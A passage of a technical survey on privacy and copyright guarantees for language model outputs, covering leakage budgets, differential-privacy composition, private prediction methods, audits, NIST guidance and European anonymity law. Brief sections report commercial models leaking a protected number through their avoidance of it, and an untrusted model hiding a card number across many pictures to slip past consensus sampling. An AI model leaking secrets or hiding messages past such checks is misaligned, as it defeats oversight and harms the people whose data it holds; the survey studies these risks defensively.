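A random six-digit code in a private document comes much closer to meeting these conditions. It has exactly a million possible values, and an outsider has no reason to think one more likely than another. No reply can leak more than log₂ of a million, or about 20 bits, so the provider has an upper limit on L without searching over prompts.

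Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Only Disclosure*, built a leakage budget for secrets like this. A small model on the user's own device reads the private document, while a stronger model in the cloud sees only what the user approves. The device adjusts the cloud model's next-token probabilities to fit the document. For each token, it subtracts from the budget the KL divergence between the adjusted probabilities and a public reference built from the cloud model's replies alone. Once the budget runs out, the rest of the answer comes from the public reference. Because the device measures each deduction as the answer is generated, nobody has to find the worst prompt.

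With a budget of 4 nats, or 5.8 bits, the theorem limits the cloud provider's chance of guessing the code to 34%. Budgets add up over answers about the same document, so the limit rises to about 89% after three answers, and after four the theorem gives no limit. In tests with budgets of 4 and 16 nats, the code never appeared in the answers.

A system needs a large leakage allowance when a good answer depends on the private facts. Yuan and colleagues hid the numbers in school mathematics problems from the cloud model. With no limit on leakage, their system raised the small model's accuracy from 41% to 83%. It counted an average of 52 to 72 nats of leakage per answer across the two small models they tested. With a limit of 16 nats or less, accuracy stayed close to that of the cloud model alone. Such counts can overstate the real leakage. In *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026), which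 also counts leakage for each token, the measured leakage was about 17% of the amount counted.

Telling a model to keep a secret is a poor substitute for bounding how much its answers reveal. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models a number to protect. The models refused every direct request for it, but most tended to avoid the number when answering harmless requests, which left traces in those replies. A trained decoder recovered 82% of four-digit secrets exactly from such replies by Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 0.01% by chance.

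Passwords, account numbers and a choice among a few listed sites could all qualify for a proved limit on what answers reveal, as long as the provider can count each person's questions and the reference model has not learned the secret.

For knowledge of how to carry out a laboratory procedure, however, there is no simple upper limit on L, because nobody can list all the possible versions of the procedure. There is still no suitable reference model, because honest users need most of the same facts. Belief is also a poor measure of uplift. A reply that makes someone certain of a method they already considered 90% likely leaks only 0.15 bits, but it may persuade them to begin.

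## How guarantees add up over many uses

Most output guarantees weaken with repeated use. For example, a leakage budget for a secret code shrinks with every answer. How fast a guarantee weakens depends on whether the losses from separate uses can partly cancel out, and on whether the developer uses the budget before releasing the model or while the model is answering.

### Adding up privacy losses

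Basic composition for differential privacy (DP) adds up the ε and δ values of all the analyses. If a hospital runs 1,000 analyses of the same records, each with an ε of 0.1 and a δ of zero, the total ε is at most 100. That bound allows one patient's record to change the probability of a result by a factor of about 10⁴³, so it guarantees practically nothing.

This sum is the total privacy loss when every analysis reveals as much as it can, always in the same direction. The survey in which people sometimes answer falsely shows why that is too pessimistic. With an ε of 0.1, a person answers truthfully 52.5% of the time. If the researcher repeats the question, each true reply has a privacy loss of +0.1 and each false reply has a loss of −0.1, so the average loss is only 0.005. After 1,000 replies, the total loss averages 5, with a standard deviation of about 3.2, so a total near the sum of 100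 is practically impossible.

Advanced composition makes use of this by allowing a small extra probability δ′ for unlucky runs. In the version that Ponomareva and colleagues give, k uses of an (ε, δ) algorithm together have

total ε = ε · √(2k · ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

total δ = kδ + δ′

With δ′ at 10⁻⁶, the two terms of the hospital's total ε are 16.6 and 10.5, which add up to about 27. This is much lower than 100 but still allows a factor of about 600 billion. Basic composition gives the lower total for fewer than 35 such analyses.

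Rényi accounting keeps more information about how the loss varies. Let P and Q be the output distributions with and without the record. For a chosen order α above 1, the software computes the Rényi divergence

D = ln( E_Q[(P/Q)^α] ) / (α − 1)

where E_Q is the average over outputs drawn from Q. A higher α gives more weight to rare outputs with a very large ratio. For a fixed α, the divergences of successive uses simply add up, and at the end the software converts the total with

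ε = D + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1)

It tries several values of α and keeps the lowest ε. Each hospital analysis has a divergence of at most 0.005α, so 1,000 analyses together have a divergence of at most 5α. The lowest ε is about 22, at an α of about 2.7.

Privacy-loss-distribution accounting, which Google used for VaultGemma, computes the probability of every possible total privacy loss. For 1,000 survey replies, it gives an ε of about 19 at the same δ. The calculation requires details of how each step works, because a step's ε alone doesn't determine the distribution of its privacy loss.

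These totals are for repeated use of the same records. If each of the 1,000 analyses used a different part of the data, every record would be used once and the total ε would stay at 0.1. This rule is called parallel composition.

### Spending the budget before or after release

A developer who trains a model with DP-SGD adds up all the privacy loss before release. Every answer the model then gives is post-processing, which adds no further loss, so VaultGemma's ε stays at 2.0 however many prompts it answers.

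Private prediction limits how much the private data can affect each answer, instead of how much it can affect the model. The developer trains the model in the ordinary way and keeps the parameters secret, since the guarantee gives no protection if someone steals them. This can need less noise, because an answer contains much less information than a billion parameters. But generating each token uses the private data again, so a 500-token answer counts as 500 uses.

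Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024), in *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models*, introduced PMixED, a method of this kind. The developer splits the private data into 80 parts and fine-tunes a copy of a public model on each. For every token, the software picks each copy with a 3% chance. It mixes each chosen copy's probabilities with the public model's until the mixture's Rényi divergence from the public model is within a limit, then averages the mixtures and draws the token from the average. About 9% of the time it picks no copy, and the token comes from the public model alone. The privacy unit is a whole part of the data, so PMixED can protect a person with many records if all those records are in the same part.

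With an ε of 8 for 1,024 tokens, PMixED had a perplexity of 31.95 on Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and lower is better. The public model scored 38.63 and a model fine-tuned without privacy scored 25.11, so PMixED kept about half of the benefit of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with DP-SGD at the same ε gave a perplexity about one point higher than PMixED's, even though its guarantee covered only single samples. But the DP-SGD model can answer any number of queries, whereas PMixED uses up its budget in about 750 words. By the conversion formula above, converting from Rényi divergence uses 5.8 of the 8, which leaves about 0.002 per token. Flemings and colleagues say the query budget is perhaps the method's biggest limitation.

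### Protecting text in the prompt

Private prediction can also protect documents that a model reads while answering. In *DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025), a provider wants to paraphrase court records without revealing names, dates or case numbers. The provider tags these words, and the software runs the model with and without them. The software then mixes the two sets of probabilities so that the result stays close to the probabilities computed without the tagged words.

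For paraphrases of up to 900 tokens, the average ε ranged from 16 to 66, with a δ of 0.001. The conversion adds a fixed 6.9 or so to each ε, and the rest is between 0.01 and 0.07 per token. Even an ε of 16 allows probabilities to differ by a factor of nearly 9 million, so the theorem doesn't rule out an attacker picking the right name out of five.

In tests with five candidates, attackers picked the right one 26% to 29% of the time against DP-Fusion, compared with up to 63% against an ordinary paraphrase and 20% by chance. However, deleting the tagged words before paraphrasing protected them about equally well. DP-Fusion's perplexity on the original documents was 1.42 to 1.46, compared with 1.46 after deletion and 1.03 with the full text, so it preserved little that deletion would have lost. Neither method protects sensitive words that the tagging software misses, and the software Thareja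 and colleagues tried missed about 4%.

Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*, generate new texts that resemble a set of private ones, such as hospital discharge notes. For each token, the model runs once with each of B real notes in the prompt and once with none. A language model gives every possible token a score before it calculates probabilities. The software measures how much each note changes the scores, limits each change to between −C and C, and adds the average change to the scores without any note. Limiting only the change means that what the model already knows about English costs no privacy. After T tokens at sampling temperature τ, the total loss is

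ρ = T · C² / (2B²τ²)

where ρ (rho) means that the Rényi divergence of every order α is at most ρα. An ε of 10 with a δ of 10⁻⁶ corresponds to a ρ of about 1.35, or 0.0027 per token for a 500-token note. If the budget is small, C has to be small too, and the output approaches that of the model without any notes.

At an ε of 10, the generated notes scored about 71% to 74% on MAUVE, a measure of how closely a set of texts resembles real ones. Generating them took 8 to 16 runs of the model per token, while an earlier method needed 64 to 128 for similar quality. But the same model scored 68.6% without using any real notes, so the private data improved the score by only a few points. Each real note contributes to only one generated note, so by parallel composition a thousand generated notes have the same ε as one. A patient with several real notes gets weaker protection.

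### PAC privacy

*Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) measures the loss differently. The developer forms, for example, 128 overlapping subsets of the records, with every record in exactly half of them, and picks one subset at random as the real training set. An attacker may know every record and the models trained on all 128 subsets, but not which subset is the real one. Before seeing any answers, the attacker has a 50% chance of correctly guessing whether a given record is in the real set. PAC privacy limits how much the answers can raise that chance.

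*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, published in September 2026, applies this to text. The 128 models vote on each token. If they all agree, the token reveals nothing about which model is the real one, so the software adds no noise. If they disagree, it adds noise to the real model's vote, in an amount that depends on the disagreement.

The software also has to keep track of what an attacker could have learned so far. Suppose earlier answers have narrowed the real subset down to two candidates, and the attacker finds a prompt on which exactly those two models disagree. Noise calibrated to all 128 models could then be far too weak. Zhu and colleagues update the probability of each subset after every answer and calibrate the next noise to those probabilities. They prove that the total leakage after T answers is at most bT, where b is the limit for one answer, even if the attacker chooses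 each prompt based on earlier answers.

With b at 2⁻³² nats per token, the attacker's chance of guessing correctly is at most 51.08% after a million tokens. The bound's margin above 50% grows roughly with the square root of the number of tokens, so the bound is about 61% after 100 million tokens. After about 3 billion tokens, it no longer limits the attacker's chance of guessing correctly.

At this setting, the system kept 74% of the benefit of the private data. It predicted 42.4% of next tokens correctly, compared with 38.2% for the public model and 43.9% for a model trained on all the records. All 128 models agreed on about 83% of the tokens. In a comparison with equal limits on an attacker's success, the system kept 98% of its benefit at every length from 100 to a million tokens, while PMixED kept at most 56% at 100 tokens and 1% to 3% at a million. The test used a small model and 2,048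 articles, too few for PMixED's usual 80 parts.

However, this guarantee is weaker than DP, which holds for every dataset and doesn't need a random choice of records. It also doesn't prevent extraction. In one experiment, the researchers made every model whose subset contained a planted string vote for that string. At a budget of 2⁻¹⁶ nats, the system printed the string about half the time, whether or not the real subset contained it. An attacker learned almost nothing about which records the developer had used but could still obtain the string, so this guarantee would do little to protect a secret such as a customer's account number.

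### Copying and hidden messages over many answers

The factor of 2^k in near access-freeness (NAF) applies to a single answer. For m answers in a row, the factors multiply, so

P(E) ≤ 2^(mk) · P_ref(E)

where E is now a set of whole conversations. Suppose a user would have a 2⁻²⁰⁰ chance of piecing a certain work together from the reference model's answers. If k is 1, the limit for the deployed model is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ after 100 prompts and 1 after 200, which is no protection at all.

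A model can use up this entire allowance. For example, a work might be 200 bits long, and the reference model might answer every prompt with a fair coin flip. The deployed model answers prompt j with bit j of the work. Each answer is at most twice as probable as under the reference, so k is 1, and after 200 prompts the user has the entire work. Advanced composition has no counterpart here because NAF limits the ratio of probabilities only from above. In the survey, true and false replies partly cancelled out, but here every answer adds a full bit.

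The bound is much tighter when the whole work appears in a single answer. If the reference model outputs the work with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰, the deployed model outputs it with probability at most 2⁻¹⁹⁹. The chance that it appears in at least one of 200 answers is at most 200 times that, or about 2⁻¹⁹¹. The number of prompts therefore matters most when a user can combine material from many answers.

Consensus sampling, which returns an answer only if several models could have written it, behaves similarly. In the three-model example with R at 20, the chance of a bad answer was at most 2 in 100,000 per answer. The limit on the chance of at least one bad answer grows in proportion to the number of answers and reaches 100% at 50,000 answers. For harm that needs a combination of m answers, the factors of R for each answer multiply to R^m.

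A model can split a hidden message across many outputs. Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts, using two ordinary sources and one that hid a 20-digit card number in every picture. It never returned a picture containing the number, and with R set to 4 it never abstained. At that setting, an untrusted model can add at most 2.3 bits to each picture. The card number takes 67 bits, so the limit does not rule out a model spreading it over 29 pictures.

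### Filters and odometers

The composition formulas assume that someone fixes the number of uses and the ε of each one in advance. But an analyst might look at the first results and decide to use a larger ε for the next question. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) introduced two tools for this situation.

A privacy filter enforces a limit on total privacy loss. If the limit is ε = 1 and the analyst has already used 0.5 and 0.3, the filter blocks a further use of 0.3 but allows one of 0.2. A privacy odometer gives an upper bound on the loss so far, which the analyst can read at any time, but doesn't enforce a fixed total.

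With basic composition, the total privacy bound is the same whether each ε is chosen in advance or along the way. With advanced composition, the first filters had slightly worse constants than the ordinary formula, as *DDUO* (2021) explains, but *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) gives filters that essentially match it. Odometers are harder to build because their readings must be valid even if the analyst stops when the results look most revealing. The 2016 paper proves that any odometer must sometimes be worse than ordinary composition by a small, slowly growing factor.

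Both tools require the ε of each use to be known in advance. The actual privacy loss from an answer is often much smaller. *Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram, 2024) describes an adaptive version of PMixED that counts this actual loss instead. When the private and public models predict very different probabilities for the next token, the software uses the public model alone. Otherwise, it calculates the loss from those probabilities.

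The total ε for nearly 100,000 tokens was about 5.25, with a better perplexity than DP-SGD at an ε of 8. But this total depends on the private data, so publishing it would reveal something about that data. Stopping when the total reached a limit would also leak information, because when the service stopped would depend on the data. The service therefore can't promise in advance that the total will stay below 5.25. The PAC method avoids this problem by counting the same b for every token, including tokens all the models agree on.

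### Budgets in a deployed service

A service that uses private prediction has to decide whether to set a budget for each account or a single budget for the whole service. The people whose records it holds need a limit on what all users can learn together. If 1,000 accounts each have a budget of 0.1 and their owners pool the answers, the total ε is 100 or about 27, the same as for the hospital's 1,000 analyses. A budget for each account therefore protects only against users who don't cooperate or open extra accounts. A single budget limits what users can learn even if they cooperate, but one heavy user can exhaust it for everybody unless the service also caps each account's share.

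Under NAF, 20 cooperating accounts that send ten prompts each can combine as much material as one account that sends 200. A developer could keep a separate total for each protected work, since most prompts are unrelated to a given novel and may add almost nothing to its total. The developer would need a suitable reference model for every work and would still have to count all the accounts together.

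Retraining on the same records also adds to the loss, even for models trained with DP. Suppose a developer retrains every month with VaultGemma's guarantee and releases each version. After a year, basic composition gives an ε of 24 for every record that was in all twelve runs, which allows a factor of 26 billion. Advanced composition gives an even higher total when each ε is this large. If the losses in each run roughly follow a bell curve, as they often do in long DP-SGD runs, combining the full loss distributions gives an ε of about 7 and a factor of a little over 1,000. To do this, the developer must keep the details of each run's accounting, not just its published ε. Withdrawing an old version doesn't restore the budget, because people may have saved its answers or parameters.

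Training a new version does not weaken the privacy guarantee for the old records if the developer starts from the earlier DP-trained model and trains it only on new records. The old records then affect the new version only through a model that already has a guarantee, so the new training counts as post-processing for those records. Test runs also count as uses of the data, so a developer who trains ten versions on the private data and releases the best one has used the data ten times.

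For PAC privacy, each new version should keep the same secret subset and continue the same budget. If the developer drew a new subset each time, a given record would have a 99.9% chance of being in at least one of ten versions. An attacker who guessed that the developer had used the record would almost always be right, so a limit on how much the answers improve that guess would be worthless.

When the budget runs out, the service can stop answering or switch to a public model that never saw the private data. It can't refill the budget every month and still claim the same total, because earlier losses still count. After twelve refills, the total is thirteen times the original budget. Spreading the budget more thinly from the start has much the same effect as switching to the public model. In the comparison with PAC privacy, the public model alone generated 85% to 98% of a million tokens under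 PMixED's best settings for that number.

The service can also use its budget once, to train a model that it can release. Zhu and colleagues had their private system label 210,000 public images and trained a new classifier on the labels. The classifier correctly labeled 91.9% of the images in a standard test, and an attacker has at most a 50.49% chance of telling whether a given record was in the private data. Anyone can query the classifier without limit, because it learned about the private images only through those labels. This method requires public data that resemble the private data. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* lists applying it to text as future work.

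## From a proved bound to a deployment promise

A hospital that buys a fine-tuned model, or a court that has to decide whether the model leaked someone's diagnosis, can't do much with a proved inequality until somebody restates it in terms of the particular data, model and event. Whoever restates it can easily promise more than the proof supports.

### A sample promise

Suppose a company fine-tunes a public language model on a hospital's discharge notes. It uses differentially private (DP) training, with all of one patient's notes as the privacy unit. The company could make this promise:

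> We fine-tuned versions 1.0 and 1.1 of this assistant on the discharge notes of 80,000 patients, written between 2019 and 2025. Adding or removing all of one patient's notes changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of 7.4 (ε = 2), plus one in 100 million (δ = 10⁻⁸). These figures cover both versions and all our test runs together, however many questions people ask. For example, suppose someone would have a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a patient's record number if we had left out that patient's notes. With the notes included, the chance is at most 7.4 in a million. The guarantee doesn't cover the public model we started from, anything users type into the assistant, or mentions of a patient in other patients' notes. It doesn't limit false or harmful answers.

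Leaving out any part of this could mislead the hospital. If the unit were missing, most readers would assume that the guarantee protects people. If it protected only single notes, a patient with 30 notes would have an ε of 60, which allows a factor of about 10²⁶.

Readers need to know ε, because "trained with differential privacy" would be just as true of a model with an ε of 20 and a factor of 485 million. They also need δ, because a developer can often lower the reported ε by choosing a larger δ after training. In the December 2023 draft of NIST's guidelines, Near and colleagues give an example in which the same guarantee converts to an ε of 1.45 with a δ of 10⁻², or an ε of 4.39 with a δ of 10⁻²⁰. With 80,000 patients, a δ of 10⁻² would by itself permit an algorithm that published about 800 patients' notes in full. The draft therefore recommends also reporting the original parameters,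 so that others can redo the conversion.

If the promise didn't list the data it covers and excludes, the hospital might think it also protected billing records, or notes that a doctor pastes into a prompt. If it didn't list the model versions it covers, the hospital might expect the same ε after every update, even though each retraining on the same notes adds to the privacy loss.

The theorem doesn't prove that "the assistant won't reveal patient data". If 30% of patients have diabetes, an outsider who guesses that a given patient has it is already right 30% of the time. The theorem's limit is 7.4 times that, which is more than 100%, so it guarantees nothing about this guess. The limit in the record-number example covers a guess about only one patient. If someone makes one guess about each of the 80,000 patients, the limit on the chance of at least one correct guess rises to 59%.

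### Private fine-tuning of an ordinary model

The most important exclusion in the sample promise is the public model. *VaultGemma* warns that calling such an assistant "private" can create a false sense of security, because DP fine-tuning doesn't erase personal details that the public model has already memorized. Anyone who can download the public model can search its parameters for those details.

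Suppose a patient's phone number is on many web pages, and the public model gives it in 20% of its answers to a certain prompt. The reference model in the guarantee is the same public model, fine-tuned without her notes, so it may give the number just as often. Even with an ε of zero, the assistant could reveal the number 20% of the time. The patient would have good reason to complain, although the company's DP claim would be true.

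The company could instead start from a model pretrained with DP, such as VaultGemma. If a patient's details appeared in one pretraining sequence and in her hospital notes, her total ε would be at most 4, which allows a factor of 55. But VaultGemma's guarantee would give little or no protection to someone whose details appeared in many sequences, and the assistant would probably be less capable.

### Checking the software

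The theorem applies to an algorithm, but the hospital gets the result of a program that may differ from that algorithm. Code reviewers look for such differences in the noise, the sampling and the accounting.

Some mistakes leave no visible sign. VaultGemma's software computes each update in 64 rounds and adds noise in every round. The standard deviation of the summed noise grows with the square root of the number of independent draws, so each round needs an eighth of the standard deviation intended for the whole update. A programmer who divided by 64 instead would add only an eighth of the intended noise. Training would run normally, and the model would probably be more accurate than expected.

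Sampling errors are just as hard to notice. The usual accounting assumes that every example has the same independent chance of entering each batch, but ordinary training software shuffles the data and goes through it in order. If a developer uses this accounting with shuffled data, the true ε can be much higher than the reported one. For VaultGemma, Google used an accounting method designed for its padded and truncated random batches.

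The accounting also has to use the real run's noise level, batch size and number of steps, and include every other run that used the protected data. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, stresses that privacy statements should be fully quantified and account for the tuning of training settings. *VaultGemma* describes seven runs at different learning rates for each configuration Google used to plan the training, but its section on privacy accounting doesn't mention them. If those runs used the same data and helped Google choose the final settings, a complete ε would have to account for them.

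Near and colleagues' draft advises developers to use well-tested libraries instead of writing their own DP code. Google used such libraries for VaultGemma's clipping, noise and accounting.

### What an audit can refute

Auditors can also attack the program directly. They train many models, half with a planted test record and half without it, and then try to tell which models trained on the record. If the software satisfies DP, the detection rate is at most e^ε times the false-positive rate, plus δ. The measured rates therefore give a lower bound on ε:

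ε ≥ ln( (detection rate − δ) / false-positive rate )

Suppose the auditors train 1,000 models of each kind. Their test flags 300 of the models with the record and 10 of those without it. From these rates, the auditors estimate that ε is at least 3.4. After they allow for sampling error, their lower bound is about 2.7 at 95% confidence, which refutes a claim that ε is 2. In 2022, Florian Tramèr and colleagues used this method on a published training program with a claimed ε of 0.21 and showed that the true value was at least 2.79.

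An audit can't confirm a claimed ε. If the test fails to distinguish models trained with a record from models trained without it, a better test might succeed, or a different record might be easier to detect. A failure with a probability of 10⁻⁸ will almost certainly not occur in a few thousand runs. The number of runs also limits which claims an audit can refute. Even if the software added no noise and the test was always right, training 1,000 models of each kind could only show that ε is at least 5.6. Refuting a claim that ε is 8 would take about 11,000 of each.

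Training a large model thousands of times is too expensive, but auditors can instead plant many records in a single run, as Thomas Steinke, Milad Nasr and Matthew Jagielski showed in 2023. The auditors toss a coin for each of 1,000 records to decide whether to include it, then use the finished model to guess which records were included. If the training meets the claimed ε of 2 with a negligible δ, they can expect to guess correctly at most 88% of the time. If they guess 930 correctly, the claim is almost certainly false, because the chance of doing at least that well if it were true is less than two in a million. If they guess 600 correctly, the result shows only that ε is at least about 0.3.

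### NIST's guidelines and the choice of ε

NIST finalized SP 800-226, its guidelines on DP claims, in March 2025. NIST (2025) says they help people evaluate the promises made and not made when DP is deployed, including in machine learning. According to NIST, the changes from the draft mainly made the language more precise.

The draft arranges the parts of a DP guarantee in a pyramid, with the parameters and the privacy unit at the top, the correctness of the algorithms in the middle, and access control and data collection at the bottom. Each layer depends on those below it. For example, if hackers steal the hospital's original notes, the assistant's ε no longer matters to the patients.

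Near and colleagues consider the unit of privacy in many ways more important than ε, and recommend using all of one person's data as the default unit. A weaker unit can be hard to interpret. If the unit is one person's data for one day, the guarantee protects what someone did on a single day but may not hide what they do every day.

The draft reports a consensus that ε values up to 1 give strong protection in most cases. Many real deployments have used values between 1 and 20, and experiments show that values near 20 don't always protect people in practice. The draft lists the choice of ε as an open question, and Gary Howarth, who co-wrote the final version, says there is "no simple answer" for how to balance privacy with usefulness.

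A customer can work out what ε they need from the event that worries them. If an outsider has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a record number and the hospital will accept ten in a million, an ε of up to 2.3 is enough, ignoring δ. If the chance of a correct guess about diabetes starts at 30% and the hospital wants to keep it from rising above 40%, ε must be 0.29 or less by the same calculation.

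Customers often don't get the numbers they need for this. *We Need a Standard* (Dibia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that real deployments often don't fully disclose their guarantees, and proposes a standard privacy label. A label helps only if its numbers are consistent. An online sample label, *Differential Privacy Deployment Facts*, lists an ε of 2.0, a δ of 10⁻⁷ and a ρ of 3.85, but the usual conversion formula gives an ε of about 19.6 for that ρ and δ. The sample's unit is one user's data for one day, so even an ε of 2.0 would become 60 for a month of someone's data.

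### When European law treats a model as anonymous

In Europe, a developer may want to promise that a model is anonymous, because data protection law doesn't apply to anonymous information. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, says in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model qualifies only if, for any person in the training data, the likelihood of extracting their personal data from the model, or of obtaining it through queries, is "insignificant", taking into account all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

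The opinion lists DP among the techniques that regulators should consider, but doesn't specify a value of ε. It also lists code reviews, documentation and resistance to attacks, but treats none of them as conclusive. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. If the developer's documents don't let a regulator confirm that the measures work, the regulator may find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

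DP is stricter than the opinion's standard in one respect, because it covers every possible attack, including ones nobody is likely to use. But it doesn't guarantee that the risk is insignificant. With an ε of 2, an attacker who is 50% sure that someone was a patient could become 88% sure. The standard also applies to each person, so a guarantee that covers only single sequences or notes may not be enough.

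The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (draft adopted in July 2026) come closer to the reasoning behind DP. They suggest a comparison for cases where nobody can trace how a system reached a conclusion about a person. In their example, someone draws a conclusion about John Smith from data released after anonymisation. The developer then repeats the anonymisation without his records. If the conclusion follows equally well, it comes from knowledge about the population and doesn't count against anonymity. DP makes the same comparison, but limits the difference in advance for every person, dataset and conclusion.

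Under the draft, a dataset counts as anonymous only if anonymisation works for everyone in it, and developers should not use the word "anonymous" if people are still identifiable. The draft also recommends regular reassessment, because attacks improve and more outside information becomes available. These changes do not weaken a DP bound, but further releases from the same data do. Public consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026, according to the law firm Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping and Blockchain* (2026).

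### Who pays for a copy

A promise about copyright must also specify who pays if a copy appears anyway, because even a careful user may be liable. Cohen notes that some legal scholars would require, for liability, that the user caused the copying in some way. Cohen proposes that the provider cover the user's costs if the copied work appears too often in the training data.

The idea fits Cohen's clean-room theorem, which assumes that at most one item in the data stems from each protected work. Suppose a user would have a one-in-a-billion chance of copying a certain song with a model that had never trained on it. With an ε of 5 for each item and a negligible δ, group privacy gives these limits for the real model:

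| Items that stem from the song | Limit on the chance of copying it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000015% |
| 2 | 0.0022% |
| 3 | 0.33% |
| 4 | 49% |

If the training data contained the song once, a copy in the output probably means the user was careless or extremely unlucky. If it contained the song four times, the provider's failure to remove duplicates is a plausible cause.

The rule would be hard to apply. Users can't count the items without access to the provider's data, and the parties could disagree about whether a parody or a cover version counts. Providers would pay most often for famous works, which are the hardest to deduplicate. Someone who deliberately asked for a famous song could also claim the money, unless they had to show that they had been careful, which nobody can measure reliably. A careful user who happened to copy a work that was in the data only once would get nothing.

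### Proofs in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Amer and colleagues ask anyone who proposes an AI system to specify exactly what they are assuring, and to separate proved guarantees from measured reliability and untested expectations. For the hospital's assistant, the main claims might look like this:

| Claim | Support | What could undermine it |
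|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuned model reveals little about any one patient's notes | DP theorem, code review, audit | A bug, or another release from the same notes |
| The assistant never emails anyone outside the hospital | A monitor that checks every address | A route the monitor doesn't cover |
| It rarely helps with requests to make dangerous drugs | Tests with ordinary and hostile prompts | A new jailbreak |
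| Outsiders can't use it | Staff logins and usage records | A stolen account |

Only the first claim rests on a theorem about the model's outputs, and even for that claim the other evidence may matter more than ε. If reviewers think there is a 1% chance that an undetected bug voids the guarantee, they can only limit the chance of revealing a record number to about 1%, not 7.4 in a million. Lowering ε from 2 to 1 would hardly change that limit, but a second code review might.

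The claim about dangerous drugs rests on a failure rate measured in testing. That rate doesn't cover new kinds of request, so the hospital also needs to monitor use and limit access. Only uplift trials can measure how much a successful request would help someone.

Amer and colleagues add that someone must have the information, time and authority to challenge the system's decisions and suspend its use. They don't think a routine human approval step is enough. They would also count the harm from refusals, such as when a filter keeps an overdose warning from a doctor.

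If someone steals the model's parameters, the DP guarantee for the patients' notes still holds. But the evidence against misuse no longer applies, because the thief can bypass the logins and monitoring and remove the refusals.
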